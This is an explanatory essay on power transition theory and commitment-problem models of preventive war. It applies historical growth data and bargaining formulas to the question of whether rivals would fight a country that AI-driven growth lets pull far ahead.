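# Power transition theory and how rivals respond to a fast-growing economic leader

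## What it means for one state to outgrow another

Power transition theory tries to explain why great powers go to war with one another. Its central claim is that the danger peaks when a rising state catches up with the leading one, and scholars have applied it to Germany and Britain before 1914 and to China and the United States today. It belongs to a group of theories in international relations that trace war to shifts in states' relative power. Economic growth drives many of these shifts. An economy that grows a few percentage points faster than its neighbours gains little on them in a year, but after thirty years it may be able to pay for an army that none of them can match.

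The theories disagree about which changes are dangerous. Most of the research is about a challenger that gains on the leader, and much less is about a leader that keeps pulling further ahead of everyone else. The second case has gained attention because artificial intelligence (AI) might speed up growth in the country that masters it first.

### Relative power

*Relative power* is a state's capabilities, such as soldiers, weapons, money, industry and technology, measured against another state's. The comparison matters more than the amount, since the strongest navy of 1870 would have lost quickly to the fleets of 1913. A state can therefore grow richer while becoming weaker relative to its rivals, as Britain did before the First World War. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that British output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, while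 German output more than tripled. Over that period, Britain's economy went from 39 percent larger than Germany's to about 5 percent smaller.

That comparison already uses the standard shortcut of approximating relative power by the ratio of two states' gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP matters for power because a government pays for its soldiers, shipyards and laboratories out of what the economy produces, and in a long war the side that produces more can replace its losses for longer. GDP also puts a large poor country and a small rich one on a single scale, because it combines the number of workers with how much each produces. Estimates of GDP go back centuries for many countries, unlike measures of other sources of power, such as the quality of generals. But GDP is an imperfect measure of power. On Maddison's figures, China's economy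 was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820, and Britain won a war against China two decades later.

### Overtaking and pulling away

*Overtaking*, the "transition" in power transition theory, happens when a rising state passes the leading state. Germany's output rose from 72 percent of Britain's in 1870 to 106 percent in 1913. Germany grew by 2.81 percent a year over that period and Britain by 1.90 percent, a difference of less than one percentage point. At those steady rates, Germany would have overtaken Britain around 1907. *Parity*, or rough equality of power, comes before overtaking and is commonly said to begin when the rising state reaches 80 percent of the leader's power. Germany would have reached that threshold, at the same rates, in the early 1880s.

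The United States also overtook Britain, and did so sooner. American output rose from 98 percent of Britain's in 1870 to 2.3 times Britain's in 1913, but the two countries did not go to war over it. Overtaking alone, then, can't be enough to cause a war. Power transition theory also requires the rising state to be a *dissatisfied state*, one that wants to change the rules of the international order and how it distributes benefits.

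The present-day case is China and the United States. China's economy has grown by almost 9 percent a year on average since 1990, according to *Unpacking China's GDP* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Whether China has overtaken the United States depends on how yuan are converted into dollars. The World Bank figures behind Our World in Data's *Data update* adjust for differences in living costs, so that a haircut counts for the same amount in both countries. On that basis, China passed the United States around the mid-2010s and reached about $35 trillion in 2024, against about $25 trillion for the United States. At market exchange rates the United States is still ahead, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (October 2026), a wire report on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, ranks China second. The adjusted figures are a better guide to how many soldiers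 and ships a state can pay for at home, and the exchange-rate figures are a better guide to how much oil or foreign machinery it can buy.

*Pulling away* is the opposite movement, in which the leading state grows faster than its rivals and the gap widens. Britain in the early industrial revolution is the usual example, though it first had to catch up. Its output was about 55 percent of France's in 1700, level with France's by 1820, and 39 percent higher by 1870. Its share of world output rose from 2.9 percent in 1700 to 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.0 percent in 1870. Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 rest on weaker documents and more conjecture. Britain's lead over China in output per person was larger, at a little under three times China's level in 1820 and six times in 1870.

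Historians call this split between the industrialising countries and the rest the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House asked whether AI might bring a second one. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, went further and considered whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output and so, without attacking anyone, gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

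The British precedent supports this less than it may seem to. Forethought says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise only if measured from 1500, long before the first steam engines; from 1700 the rise is about threefold. The gain also didn't last, because other countries adopted British methods through *technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's technology by trade, copying, hiring or theft. By 1913 Britain's share had fallen to 8.2 percent and the American share had reached 18.9 percent.

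An AI leader that pulls away from its rivals is still hypothetical. IMF forecasts reported by ABC News put 2026 growth at 2.3 percent in the United States and 4.5 percent in China, so of the two leading AI countries, China, the challenger, is still growing faster.

The leader has the most to lose from waiting when a challenger is overtaking it, whereas the other states have the most to lose from waiting when the leader is pulling away.

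### How fast the ratio moves

Suppose state A grows at a yearly rate *a* and state B at a slower rate *b*. Each year the ratio of A's output to B's gets multiplied by (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*). After *t* years it has therefore changed by that factor raised to the power *t*. Setting the result equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms (written ln) gives the time the ratio needs to double:

*t* = ln 2 / [ln(1 + *a*) − ln(1 + *b*)]

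If one economy grows 7 percent a year and another grows 2 percent, the ratio of the first to the second doubles in about 14.5 years. That is ln 2 (0.693) divided by 0.0479, the difference between ln 1.07 (0.0677) and ln 1.02 (0.0198). If both grow at the same rate, the difference is zero, and an economy eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size, however fast both grow.

| Case | Faster state, % a year | Slower state, % a year | Years for the ratio to double |
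|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against France, 1820–1870 | 2.05 | 1.43 | about 110 |
| Germany against Britain, 1870–1913 | 2.81 | 1.90 | about 78 |
| China against the United States, 2026 forecast | 4.5 | 2.3 | about 33 |
| Hypothetical: a catch-up boom | 7 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Hypothetical: fast AI-driven growth | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Hypothetical: output doubles every year | 100 | 3 | just over 1 |

The growth rates in the first two rows are Maddison's. The well-known shortcut of dividing 70 by the gap in percentage points works well enough for the top four rows. At the bottom, for 100 percent against 3 percent, it gives about 0.7 years, but the true figure is 1.04.

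In the historical rows, the most famous case of pulling away was so slow that Britain would have needed more than a century to double its size relative to France. Germany's rise, which alarmed British governments, was on course to double the ratio in 78 years. A doubling in 14.5 years still leaves time for several changes of government, a new alliance or two and a large naval programme. A doubling in three years would take less time than an American presidential term or the development of many weapons.

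A country that has been overtaken can also regain the lead by growing faster. In 2024, the price-adjusted size of the US economy was about $25 trillion, and China's was about $35 trillion. If American growth jumped to 30 percent a year while China's stayed at 4.5 percent, the United States would catch up in about a year and a half. Starting from 1990, China took roughly 25 years to overtake the United States.

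A leading economy can pull further ahead even if the laggard's growth speeds up too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to the Tour de France. When riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even if they pedal equally hard, because a fixed gap in time becomes a longer gap on the road. The same happens when a country follows the leader's growth path exactly, five years behind. The leader's economy is 16 percent larger if both grow at 3 percent a year, and 3.7 times as large if both grow at 30 percent. If growth keeps accelerating, as Forethought thinks it might once AI can do most human work, the ratio between the two economies keeps rising even though the delay stays the same.

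### What a state can do when it falls behind

Governments that are losing ground usually combine several strategies. *Containment* means limiting the rival's growth or reach by pressure short of war, such as trade limits and denial of technology. American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are a current example. *Internal balancing* means building up the state's own economy, technology and armed forces, while *external balancing* means seeking allies against the stronger state. *Buck-passing* means leaving other states to resist the rival, which fails if they all do the same. *Accommodation* means accepting the rival's rise and bargaining for guarantees or a share of the benefits. *Preventive war* means fighting now for fear of being weaker later.

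People often confuse preventive war with a *preemptive attack*, which a state makes because it believes the enemy will strike within days or hours. A government that wages preventive war may face no threat of attack this year or next, but it expects its odds to worsen and prefers to fight sooner. Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, is the standard example of preemption, although historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel feared it would one day build one.

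Troop movements and intercepted orders can support a case for preemption, whereas a case for preventive war has to rest on forecasts, and a growth forecast is a much weaker basis for starting a war. Governments still have good reason to describe a preventive war as a preemptive one, because a war is far easier to justify to other countries and under international law when the state that started it seems to have been about to be attacked.

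### What three theories predict

Balance-of-power theory holds that states protect themselves by keeping any one of them from dominating the rest. It considers overtaking fairly safe around the point of equality, where neither side can expect an easy win. The serious danger is a leader that widens its lead, against which other states should arm and ally. Power transition theory reverses both judgements. It considers *preponderance*, a large power advantage of one state over every other, peaceful because the weak cannot win and the strong have no need to fight. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity, so a leader that widens its lead should make war less likely. The third account is based on a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. Here the expected change in power matters more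 than its present distribution. When a challenger is catching up, the leader has a motive to strike before it is overtaken. When a leader is widening its lead, its rivals have that motive. Their motive is strongest early on, while they can still do real damage, and it is stronger the faster they expect the gap to grow. A leader growing at 30 percent a year would therefore be among the safest cases in power transition theory and, for its first few years, among the most dangerous in the commitment-problem account.

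## Power transition theory: hierarchy, parity and dissatisfaction

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. In 1980, he and his former student Jacek Kugler published the first numerical test of the theory in *The War Ledger*. Much later scholarship on rising powers builds on these two books or disputes their claims.

### Organski's premises

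In 1958, Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, followed by a few great powers, the middle powers, the small powers and the remaining colonies. The dominant state shapes the rules on trade, money, borders and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends, and other states do well or badly under them. Balance-of-power theorists start instead from the absence of a world government, which leaves each state to look after its own safety and to watch its neighbours' strength above all. Organski thought a great power's behaviour depended at least as much on what it gained from the existing rules as on its neighbours' strength.

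Organski also disagreed with balance-of-power theorists about where power comes from. They held that a government can restore a lost balance fairly quickly by buying weapons or finding an ally. Organski thought such moves mattered much less than how many people a country had, how much they produced and how well their government could use both. These change slowly, and he divided the change into three stages. A country in the stage of *potential power* is poor and mostly agricultural, so a large population gives it little power. During *transitional growth in power* it industrialises, its government learns to tax and organise, and its power grows quickly relative to countries at other stages. At *power maturity* it is rich and still growing, but countries that industrialised later are gaining on it. If every country had industrialised at the same time, their ranks would have changed much less.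 Britain industrialised first, which Organski saw as the basic reason why Germany and the United States later caught up with it.

China stayed at the stage of potential power for an unusually long time. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) discussed a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises the theory, partly for overemphasising population. If population matters so much, why wasn't China a global power decades ago? Tadeusz Kugler, one of the reviewers, answered that the Chinese government's own policies held back the economy until the reforms of the late 1970s, and that with better policies China could have been a major power decades earlier. That is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to use for forecasting, because nobody knows in advance when a government will adopt better policies.

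Organski argued that one state's preponderance keeps the peace because much weaker states expect to lose a war and the dominant state already benefits from the rules it wrote. At parity the challenger can hope to win, but it fights only if it is also dissatisfied, often because it industrialised after others had divided up the benefits. Small dissatisfied states are common, but they are too weak to fight for a new order. On this view, the United States passed Britain peacefully because it was content with the British-led order and only wanted a larger share. Organski added that speed matters, because the dominant state has little time to make room for a challenger that rises quickly.

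### The War Ledger's twenty cases

Organski and Kugler compared pairs of the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, in periods of roughly twenty years. They measured power by gross national product, a close relative of GDP, and asked whether each pair had fought a major war. In 1989 they summed up the results in a retrospective chapter:

| Relative power of the two states | Cases | Cases with a major war |
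|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (the weaker state below 80 percent of the stronger) | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars occurred among the overtakings. If they had been distributed at random across the twenty cases, the probability of this would be less than 2 percent (252 of the 15,504 possible arrangements).

That calculation treats the cases as independent, but the five cases come from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. Chan questions whether the two smaller wars belong in the list. The political scientist Jack Levy, another reviewer in DiCicco and colleagues, agreed, because none of the states that fought them was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. If each of those wars accounts for one case, and both cases are counted as peaceful, there are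 three wars in ten overtakings. All three would fall among the overtakings by chance about one time in ten. The pattern is still suggestive, but too weak to base a foreign policy on.

The middle row does not fit the popular version of the theory, in which equality itself is dangerous. All six pairs of equal states in which neither overtook the other stayed at peace, as a balance-of-power theorist would have expected. War occurred only when one state overtook the other, and half of those cases ended peacefully. Organski and Kugler concluded that overtaking was necessary for war among the strongest states but not sufficient to cause it.

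They acknowledged that major wars are so rare that their result depended on a handful, and that they had no measure of satisfaction. The lack of a measure is the more serious weakness, because dissatisfaction is supposed to explain which of the ten overtakings ended in war. If researchers infer a rising state's satisfaction from the absence of war, the theory will always fit. Later researchers tried to measure satisfaction independently, by how closely a state's alliances resembled the leader's or by the state's borrowing costs. Levy reports that every attempt has drawn substantial objections and that no consensus has emerged, although he thinks some recent work is more promising.

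### Gilpin, Copeland and Doran

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that a great war leaves the winner with rules, territory and prestige that match its strength. Economies then grow at different rates while the rules and borders stay roughly the same, until some state expects the benefits of changing the system to exceed the costs. Gilpin thought that a *hegemonic war*, a war over who leads the system, had usually closed the resulting gap between power and privilege. He also gave more thought than Organski to the choices of a leader in decline. It can find more money for its defence, cut its commitments, or attack before the challenger grows stronger, so in his account either side may start the war. Levy calls the book theoretically rich and well grounded in history, but notes that it never led to a sustained programme of empirical tests.

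Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that declining states start major wars. Under his theory of *dynamic differentials*, a rising state should prefer to wait because it will be stronger later, while a state that is militarily strong but expects a deep and unavoidable decline has a reason to fight now. His main examples include Germany in 1914, which had the best army in Europe while neighbouring Russia, with far more people and land, was industrialising. He thinks a declining state may attack a rival that is only its equal if there are just two great powers, but needs a clear military advantage if there are several, because it may have to fight more than one of them and those that stay out will gain as the war weakens it. Levy agrees that Germany acted preventively in 1914, but stresses that its leaders feared a two-front war against Russia and its ally France, not a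 war with Russia alone.

Charles Doran's power cycle theory is about changes in the direction of a state's relative power, which he measures as its share of the total capability of all the major states. *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* explains that this share rises while the state grows faster than the system as a whole, but can't keep rising at the same pace. Each year the share changes by roughly the share itself times the gap between the state's growth rate and the system's. If a state grows 7 percent a year while all the others grow 2 percent, and it holds a tenth of the system's capability, the system grows 2.5 percent and the state gains about 0.45 percentage points of share a year. At half of the system it gains 1.25 points, but at four fifths it gains only 0.8, because its own growth accounts for most of the system's. If a smaller state then grows even faster, the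 first state's share can peak and fall even though nothing has gone wrong at home.

In Doran's account of war, governments plan by extending the recent trend, but the trend breaks at four points on this curve: the bottom, the top, and the two places where a rise or a decline starts to slow. There the government has to abandon expectations it may have held for generations, and Doran argues that it becomes fearful and overreacts. The problem is worse because a state's international role lags behind its power, so a rising state has less influence than its strength would suggest and a declining one has more than it can support. Doran's example is the Crimean War. In 1852 Napoleon III of France claimed the right to protect Latin Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Russia failed to get equal recognition of its own traditional role there and went on to occupy Moldavia and Wallachia. On Doran's figures,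 Russia and Austria were both passing through critical points at the time. Joshua Goldstein, whom the P2P Foundation quotes in *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, places Doran essentially within Organski's framework, with a cycle added. Doran concedes that the change in power is nearly invisible at a point where growth merely starts to slow. He answers that expectations still change sharply, but it is hard to see how a government could be shocked by a change it could barely have noticed.

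### Objections and replies

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every premise of power transition theory. They find that no state has ever been able to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers for any extended period. They argue that transitions are very rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom caused by different rates of economic growth, and that more often a war has caused the transition by ruining one side.

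Defenders have a decent answer to the objection about hegemony. Ronald Tammen and colleagues argued in *Power Transitions* (2000), a restatement of the theory, that the dominant state is simply the strongest and can't control the other great powers single-handedly. On rarity, Levy lists at least two transitions besides the Anglo-American one: Britain's replacement of the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power, after a series of wars, and the shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe by 1648. Transitions are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. The objection that the theory reverses cause and effect is harder to answer, because a war that cripples the leading state will itself produce an overtaking, and a test with twenty-year periods may not show which came first. That objection doesn't apply to Germany and Britain, since German output overtook Britain's about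 seven years before the First World War.

Lebow and Valentino conclude that wars between rising and dominant states have not mainly been fought to defend or revise the international order. Levy largely agrees. He points out that the Anglo-German naval race was basically over by 1911–12 and that Russia was the rising power Germany feared most, which suggests that the First World War was not mainly about Britain's place at the top. He thinks balance-of-power theory, which focuses on armies and alliances in Europe, is a better starting point for explaining both world wars. He accepts that the European and global contests were connected, because Britain had long tried to stop any one state from dominating the Continent and gaining the resources to challenge it overseas. Even so, his argument seriously weakens power transition theory, because the two world wars are its best-known cases.

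Organski's followers have also never settled who starts the war, or when. In 1958 Organski argued that the challenger attacks before it catches up. By 1980 he and Kugler argued that it attacks after passing the leader, and in 2000 Tammen and colleagues reported that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the research programme by a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, under which a programme progresses if its revisions lead to new testable predictions and degenerates if they only explain away failures. They found it progressive on the whole, but saw signs of degeneration in how it treated timing, who starts the war, and the mechanism that turns a power shift into war.

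The main problem with the theory is its mechanism for war. A challenger that attacks before overtaking the leader will probably lose, and its chances improve if it waits. Organski himself called such an attack foolish. The leader has more reason to strike early, yet the theory expects it not to. Tammen and colleagues argued that a leader that started a preventive war would break its own rules and frighten its allies. Levy disagrees, because he sees no reason why allies who like the existing order would mind a broken norm more than the victory of a new power with its own rules. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition* (Can and Chan, 2022) describes the same split in the wider literature, between scholars who expect established powers to launch preventive wars and scholars who expect rising powers to launch revisionist ones. Levy sees these as two separate paths to war,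 which seems right. If so, an observer can't tell from the power ratio between two states which one is more likely to attack.

Chan's broader complaint is that the theory leaves too little to human choice. He says the same of the "Thucydides's Trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's popular version of the idea, and fears that leaders who believe in a dangerous transition may bring it about. He also lists many great-power wars that happened without any transition. J. Patrick Rhamey, who works in Organski's tradition, replied in DiCicco and colleagues that the theory is probabilistic. Parity and dissatisfaction each make war more likely, and together they make it more likely still, but never certain. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that Organski himself was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Rhamey's reply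 counters the charge of determinism, but his claim is weaker than that of Organski and Kugler, who had called overtaking a necessary condition for war among the leading states.

Power transition theory makes probabilistic claims, so testing it takes more cases than the great powers provide. Douglas Lemke supplied them in the theory's most successful extension. He argued that each region has its own smaller hierarchy within the global one, with a local leader, local rules and local challengers. If Organski was right about the great powers, parity between two neighbours who disagree about their regional order should be dangerous too. Researchers could now test the theory on dozens of states that had never competed to lead the world, which is the kind of progress DiCicco and Levy had in mind.

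### If the leader pulls away

Power transition theory implies peace when the leading state pulls away from everyone else, because the leader and its rival move from parity to preponderance, where Organski and Kugler found no wars. The end of the Cold War comes closest to a real example. The Soviet collapse left the United States far ahead of any rival, and Lemke (1997), in *The Continuation of History*, argued against more pessimistic views that the chance of a major war had fallen significantly. No great powers went to war in the decade that followed. But the American lead widened because its rival collapsed, which also left that rival in a poor position to fight.

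*The War Ledger*'s count of zero wars is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only four cases. If one in three such cases really ended in war, four in a row would still stay peaceful about a fifth of the time. The table also has no separate row for a widening gap, so it can't show whether a weaker state behaves differently when it expects to become much weaker still.

Organski's argument that the weak don't attack assumes that they compare a likely defeat with a tolerable peace. Suppose that winning a war is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth nothing, and fighting lowers either value by 10. If peace leaves the state with a position worth 40, it gains from fighting only when its chance of winning is above one half. If it expects the leader to dominate it and leave it with a position worth 10, any chance above one in five is enough, even though its strength hasn't changed.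 Chan uses Japan's 1941 attack on a much stronger United States to argue that the balance of power between two states doesn't decide whether they fight. Even so, a dissatisfied great power can choose something less risky than war, which is why Levy separates dissatisfaction from the policies that may follow from it. If the leader keeps pulling away, the weaker state's chance of winning eventually drops too low to justify an attack, however bad it expects peace to be, so Organski's prediction holds.

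The other half of Organski's argument is that the dominant state has no need to fight because it is satisfied. His followers assume this because the leader made the rules. Chan disagrees, arguing that the United States has been a revisionist power while on top. His objection is stronger when the leader is growing quickly. Doran observed that a rising state's influence trails its power. A leader that doubled its economy every few years would soon have far more power than the older rules allowed for, and it might want to rewrite them. The states falling behind would then be defending the existing order, so the theory's usual warning sign, a dissatisfied challenger, would identify the wrong state.

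The theory compares states in pairs, but rivals can combine. A leader with 40 percent of the major states' total power would be preponderant over each of three others with 20 percent, but the three together would outweigh it. Organski expected most great powers to be satisfied and to side with the leader, so any coalition of dissatisfied states would stay small. That is reasonable if the leader's growth also makes its partners richer, but much less so if they expect to end up under its control.

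For the United States and China, the theory's prediction depends on how GDP is measured. At market exchange rates, faster American growth would take the pair further from parity. On figures adjusted for living costs, the United States would have to overtake China first. If the American economy grew 30 percent a year and the Chinese economy 4.5 percent, the pair would spend only about two years at parity, meaning that the smaller economy was at least 80 percent of the larger one's size. Germany and Britain, at their growth rates before 1914, would have needed about fifty years to cross the same range. Organski's followers could still predict a peaceful transition, because the overtaking state would be the one that built much of the present order. Copeland would look first at China, which would be the state in decline.

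## Preventive war as a commitment problem

Power transition theory has no agreed mechanism for war. Another group of scholars began by asking why two governments that both know war is costly would fight when they could settle. For cases of shifting power, their answer is the commitment problem. It explains why a preventive war can make sense to a well-informed government, and roughly how large and fast a shift has to be to cause one.

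### Why war is a puzzle

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war leaves less to divide. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it in advance and keep the lives and property that the fighting destroyed. This is true even of a state that expects to gain from war, since it would gain more by getting the same result without fighting. Fearon thought that the absence of a world government, which many scholars use to explain war, explained why states are able to fight but not why they fail to find a deal that both would prefer.

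Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, the first state wins all of it with probability 0.4, and the war destroys a fifth of the territory's value. The first state can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from fighting and the second 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Settling would save the 0.2 that war destroys, so any division that gives the first state between 0.32 and 0.52 is at least as good as war for both.

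Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide, but Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this does not by itself explain why states fight over them. Two states with 40 and 60 percent chances of winning a war could draw lots for the prize at the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting. However, the loser of the draw could go to war anyway.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight. One is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it gains from exaggerating them, so the rival may offer too little. The other is the commitment problem. Powell accepts that private information matters but doubts that it can explain every war. After years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength quite well, yet some wars continue. In 1939 the British government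 became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, the opposite of what one would expect if uncertainty were the main cause.

### What a rising state can promise

Now suppose the first state's chance of winning rises from 0.4 this year to 0.8 next year and stays there, and the territory yields an income of 1 every year. The rising state offers to split the income evenly for ever. Both states prefer 0.5 a year to fighting today, which would give the rising state 0.32 a year and its rival 0.48. But next year the rising state could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting, so it would no longer accept half, and nobody could force it to honour the treaty. The most that its rival can count on after this year is the remaining 0.36, which is less than the 0.48 a year the rival can expect from fighting now.

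The rising state can also offer its rival this year's entire income while it is still weak. The rival then gets 0.52 more this year than it would from fighting, but 0.12 less in every later year, which cancels the gain after about four years. A rival that looks further ahead than that will fight, although the even split would have left both states better off.

Neither government is mistaken or unusually aggressive, and they agree about the odds, both now and later. Fearon also stressed that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on it.

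The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give way, the rising state would gain no leverage from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason for preventive war. It can't, because next year it will be better off giving way.

Fearon noted that the rising state could resolve the commitment problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. He thought this might explain the old European practice of "compensation", in which a great power that gained territory let the others gain some too. Inspections and outside guarantors are other possible remedies.

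### How large a shift has to be

Powell turned this argument into a general condition. Suppose a rising state and a declining state have something worth 1 to divide in every period. The *discount factor* δ, a number slightly below 1, is today's value of a unit received next period. The total to divide from now on is then worth *V* = 1/(1 − δ). Let *R* be what the rising state could secure by fighting now, *R′* what it could secure by fighting next period, and *F* what the declining state could secure by fighting now.

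The rising state can hand over the whole of this period's 1. From the next period on it will insist on at least *R′*, so the most it can credibly promise out of the future is *V* − *R′*, which is worth δ(*V* − *R′*) today. The declining state therefore fights if

*F* > 1 + δ(*V* − *R′*)

Since 1 + δ*V* equals *V*, subtracting *R* from both sides and rearranging gives the *inefficiency condition*:

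δ*R′* − *R* > *V* − (*R* + *F*)

The left side is the shift in power over one period. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

The simple form needs only two quantities. Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning now, *D* the amount by which that chance rises in the next period, and *d* the share of the value that war destroys. Then *R* = *p*(1 − *d*)*V*, *R′* = (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)*V* and *F* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V*. The surplus comes to *dV*. Dividing everything by *V* and letting δ approach 1, which means that the states care about the future almost as much as the present, leaves

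*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys a fifth of the value, *D* has to exceed 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A single jump from 0.4 to 0.8 meets this condition, since *D* is 0.4. If the same rise comes in twenty steps of 0.02, no step comes close to the threshold.

The threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive. It is 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the value and 0.43 if it destroys three tenths. If war destroys half, the threshold is 1, and no shift in power can justify fighting because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 1. This is a reasonable way to think about nuclear deterrence, though it applies only to wars that both sides expect to be that destructive. The comparison is similar for a limited attack like Israel's on the Osirak reactor, even though it isn't a fight for the whole prize. Because such an attack destroys little, it could be worthwhile even against a modest shift in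 power.

A state that is already very strong has less room to rise. When *d* is 0.2, a state with at least a 75% chance of winning a war can no longer rise enough to cross the threshold for preventive war.

These thresholds depend on how the model treats the damage from war. Fearon assumed that each state suffers a one-time loss, so the threshold shrinks towards zero as states become more patient, because the loss matters less relative to all future benefits. Powell assumed that war destroys a share of everything that comes afterwards. Countries do rebuild, but slowly, so the actual damage probably falls between these two assumptions, and Powell's formula probably sets the threshold too high.

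Powell found the same condition behind two other kinds of war. When a first strike brings a big advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. When the dispute is over strategic ground, each concession leaves the state that makes it weaker in the next round. Small concessions need not lead to war, because each changes the odds of winning only slightly, but a concession that changes them a lot, such as giving up a mountain pass, can.

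### How long is one period?

The condition compares the surplus with the shift in one period, but the model doesn't specify how long a period is. That looks like a serious gap, because the condition could predict war if a ten-year rise is treated as one large shift and peace if the same rise is divided into ten yearly shifts.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, closed much of this gap by modeling shifts that last any number of periods. He found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, which brings the commitment problem closer to the long rises that interested Organski. War can occur because the declining state considers where the shift will end, not just how much power it will lose in the next period. The rising state can concede everything during the shift, but it can't credibly promise further concessions afterward.

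The twenty small steps therefore avoid war only if they take long enough. In the example, the declining state fights if a unit received at the end of the climb is worth more than 0.8125 today. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this holds for any climb shorter than about seven years, so twenty quarterly steps would lead to war but twenty yearly steps would not. The table gives the longest climb from 0.4 to 0.8 that would still cause a war under different assumptions.

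| Discount rate, % a year | War destroys a tenth | War destroys a fifth | War destroys three tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 years | 21 years | no war at any speed |
| 3 | 15 years | 7 years | no war at any speed |
| 5 | 9 years | 4 years | no war at any speed |

We can compare these deadlines with growth rates by assuming, very crudely, that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. To go from 0.4 to 0.8, the rising state's output must then grow sixfold relative to its rival's. At the growth rates of 1870 to 1913, this would have taken Germany about 200 years against Britain. At the rates forecast for 2026, it would take China about 84 years against the United States. A catch-up boom of 7 percent a year against 2 percent would take 37 years. All of these are far too slow to meet the deadlines in the middle column of the table. An economy growing 30 percent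 a year against 3 percent would need just under eight years, which is close to the deadline at a 3 percent discount rate, and one that doubled every year would need less than three.

Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If a state's strength will stay flat for ten years and then jump, its rival loses nothing by waiting until shortly before the jump to attack. A long peace after everyone has seen a shift coming is therefore weak evidence that the shift is harmless.

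Speed also matters for reasons outside the model. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that governments can't know how far a rival will rise, so they use the speed of its rise as a clue. A fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding, so force makes up more of their remaining options.

### Borrowing to buy peace

In Powell's model, the rising state can pay its rival only out of the current period's income, but a state that expects to be much richer or stronger could borrow. In the example with a one-year jump and a discount factor of 0.95, fighting is worth 9.6 to the declining state and the best possible offer is worth 7.84, so the rising state could cover the gap with a loan of 1.76. At 5 percent, the interest would cost it about 0.09 a year, out of the 0.64 or more a year that it expects to receive.

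*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds a bond market to the bargaining model. In this version, higher interest on government debt makes war more likely because it makes compensation more expensive. Less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. A plausible reason is that lenders would charge more for a loan that might not be repaid if the rise never came. The loan itself also has to be plausible, and few lenders would finance a payment worth almost two years of everything two great powers are fighting over.

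### Growth that happens and arms that governments choose

Powell and Fearon treat the shift in power that motivates a preventive war as outside the two states' control. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. They call a shift *endogenous* when a government chooses it, for example by building a nuclear weapon, and *exogenous* when it results from differences in economic growth.

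Arming is a choice, so the threat of attack can deter it. Military programmes take years to produce anything, and a rival that notices one can attack before it is finished. If the investment is fully visible, this threat is enough to prevent it, and neither a shift in power nor a war occurs. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its rivals can respond. The rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in 2003 against an Iraqi nuclear programme that didn't exist.

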